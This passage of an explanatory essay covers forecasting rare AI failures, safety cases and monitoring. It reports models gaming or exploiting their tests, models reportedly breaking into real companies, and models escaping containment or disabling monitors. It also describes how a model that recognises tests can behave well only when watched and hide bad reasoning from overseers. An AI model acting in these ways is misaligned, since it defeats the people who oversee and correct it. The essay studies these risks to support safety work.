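| 1,000,000 | 2.18 | 1 in 150 |

Testers who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. After release, someone who repeated the worst of a million queries could expect to see the behaviour about once in 150 tries. The developer could learn this and train against the behaviour before anyone encountered it.

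Jones, Tong and colleagues report that their method predicted several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions, at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This is evidence against the claim that rare failures must come as a surprise.

Its errors can still be large because the forecast depends on the few most extreme queries. If the worst query in the invented test had a z of 4.5 instead of 4, its chance would be about a third as high. The forecast for a million queries would then be about 1 in 840, less than a fifth of the first forecast. An unlucky sample could therefore make a model look several times safer than it is.

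The forecast also depends on two conditions that running more queries would not ensure. The test queries must resemble those that users will send, since the method would miss a behaviour that appears only in situations the tests leave out. The model must also respond to a test query as it would to a real one.

### Models that recognise tests

The second condition is becoming harder to meet. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how someone might score or supervise it, beyond the task it has been given. Its researchers found an increase in this reasoning in tests of alignment and ability, and in games. They say metagaming does no harm in itself, but that a model would need it to get around monitoring.

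A test can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises it as a test. Suppose a model behaves well in 3,000 trials. By the 3/n rule, its rate of bad behaviour is probably below 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognises 90% of the trials as tests, and would behave well in those regardless of how it behaves elsewhere, only 300 trials count as evidence and the rate could be as high as 1 in 100. If it recognises 99.9% of them, only three trials count, which is too few to show much about the rate.

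Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. All three of Anthropic's models that broke into real companies reportedly believed they were in a simulation, and they might have been more careful otherwise. A developer therefore needs to know both how often a model recognises a test and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

Developers learn about recognition mainly from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, much as programmers learn about a crash from a stack trace. OpenAI's researchers warn that metagaming may not stay readable in that reasoning as training continues. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and it has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

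Counts of detected failures would be misleading if a newer model's failures were harder to detect. If a monitor caught half of one model's unauthorised actions but only a twentieth of its successor's, alerts would fall by 90% even if both models took the same number of such actions. Staff who watched only the alerts would conclude that the new model was much safer.

OpenAI's guidelines for training, published in September 2026, address both problems. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track how often a model recognises tests, stop work if the rate exceeds a set level, and prevent automatic graders from seeing the model's reasoning. If graders rewarded reasoning that looked good, training could teach the model to leave out whatever looked bad, as Wentworth's developers left out error messages. The rule keeps the detector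 separate from the training target, but it does not guarantee that the reasoning is complete.

### Arguing for safety before the failure

When a developer cannot risk waiting for a failure, it has to explain in advance why it expects none. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Industries where a single accident can be disastrous have long used safety cases.

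OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines cover three kinds of safeguard, and several of them respond directly to what went wrong in 2026.

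| Safeguard | Some of the measures |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit their tests |
| Containment | Have advanced models attack the closed environment and every service they could reach from it, then close the gaps |
| Monitoring | Watch actions as they happen, pause the run automatically after a serious alert, and store transcripts where nobody can alter them |

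A safety case needs as much evidence that these layers fail independently as it needs for its claims about each layer. If each of the three fails in one run out of 100, and the failures are independent, all three fail together in one run out of a million. But a model that can break out of its environment may be able to use the same skill to disable the monitor. If shared weaknesses like this make all three fail together in one run out of 1,000, the combined risk is about 1,000 times as high.

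Anthropic has worked through a hypothetical safety case for a model that might be able to cause a catastrophe, and whose developers cannot rule out that it can hide its abilities in tests or undermine monitoring. Good test scores alone would not be enough, so the developers need evidence that would hold up even if the model were trying to mislead them.

A written argument can also be wrong. Yudkowsky notes that the engineers of the Chernobyl reactor had a written theory, based on physical principles, of why it would not explode. Writing the argument down still helps, because other people can look for mistakes before the run begins, whereas crash reporting usually reveals a mistaken assumption only after a crash.

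Outside checking remains the least settled part. OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model, although its later process adds safety reviews before each stage of release. Thezvi doubts the guidelines would be enough but thinks following them fully would be a great improvement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set level of capability. At the first level, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model.

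They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.
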